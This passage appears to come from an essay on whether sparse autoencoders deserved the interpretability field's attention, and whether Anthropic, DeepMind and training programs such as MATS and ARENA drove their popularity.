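Anthropic's December 2026 decision looks largely like this, so it is weak evidence against SAEs. DeepMind's March 2025 update is stronger evidence, because Smith and colleagues named the tests that had changed their minds. But their conclusion that SAEs didn't deserve so much of the field's effort depends on the alternatives available. DeepMind's researchers could also study the internals of the newest models, and a university group without that access might reasonably have stayed with SAEs.

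The two labs' views aren't independent evidence. Nanda and colleagues took their main example from Lindsey's team, described that team's approach as similar to their own, and thanked Lindsey for feedback on their post. They did disagree about objective tasks, which Lindsey found useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research itself.

Other researchers think the theory behind SAEs was wrong. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers misread the best-known evidence for superposition. For example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars seems to have been detecting a V shape. Cammarata estimates from early checks of a large language model that, when each neuron's positive and negative sides are counted separately, about 90% of them have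 one main function. If that is right, researchers could study neurons directly, without training an SAE first.

If this is right, the field chose SAEs to solve a problem that large models mostly don't have, but DeepMind also lost hope of full understanding too soon. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but oversold, and notes that the 90% isn't comparable with earlier, much lower figures for language models. Some people at OpenAI called it a historic result, while interpretability researchers were much less enthusiastic.

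### Did the labs set the fashion?

There is good evidence that the labs' enthusiasm drew people to SAEs. Anthropic (2024) reported in April that its interpretability team had grown to 17 people, ten of them hired during 2023, and made up a significant fraction of the positions in the field. It planned to keep hiring, and the same update included research on how to scale SAEs. Anyone who wanted one of those jobs had an obvious reason to learn the method, whether or not they joined a training program.

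DeepMind's interest in SAEs owed a lot to Anthropic. Its April 2024 update used the format of Anthropic's monthly updates, and several of its experiments were attempts to replicate Anthropic's ideas. Anthropic published on induction heads in March 2022, then on toy models of superposition, and then on SAEs, and ARENA's teaching materials took up each subject afterwards.

A commenter on the December 2025 post, a longtime skeptic of mechanistic interpretability, blamed the disappointing outcome on deference to leading researchers, naming Chris Olah of Anthropic. The commenter considered the outcome entirely foreseeable and had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda. The early date makes this more than hindsight, but researchers in 2023 could not have used an objection to the whole subject to judge whether SAEs were worth trying within it.

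Nanda gave the programs a larger role, but he was talking about interpretability in general. He told Wiblin that the subject was probably too popular compared with other safety research, partly because of the appeal of understanding an alien mind and partly because of low computing costs and better teaching materials. Both explanations could be right if the programs brought people into interpretability and the labs determined what was exciting when they got there.

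People involved in DeepMind's SAE work often also took part in training programs. Nanda took on about eight MATS fellows every six months while running DeepMind's team. Callum McDougall wrote ARENA's SAE exercises and co-wrote DeepMind's update. Joshua Engels tested SAE probes as a MATS fellow and later co-wrote the post that criticized the team's 2024 SAE research.
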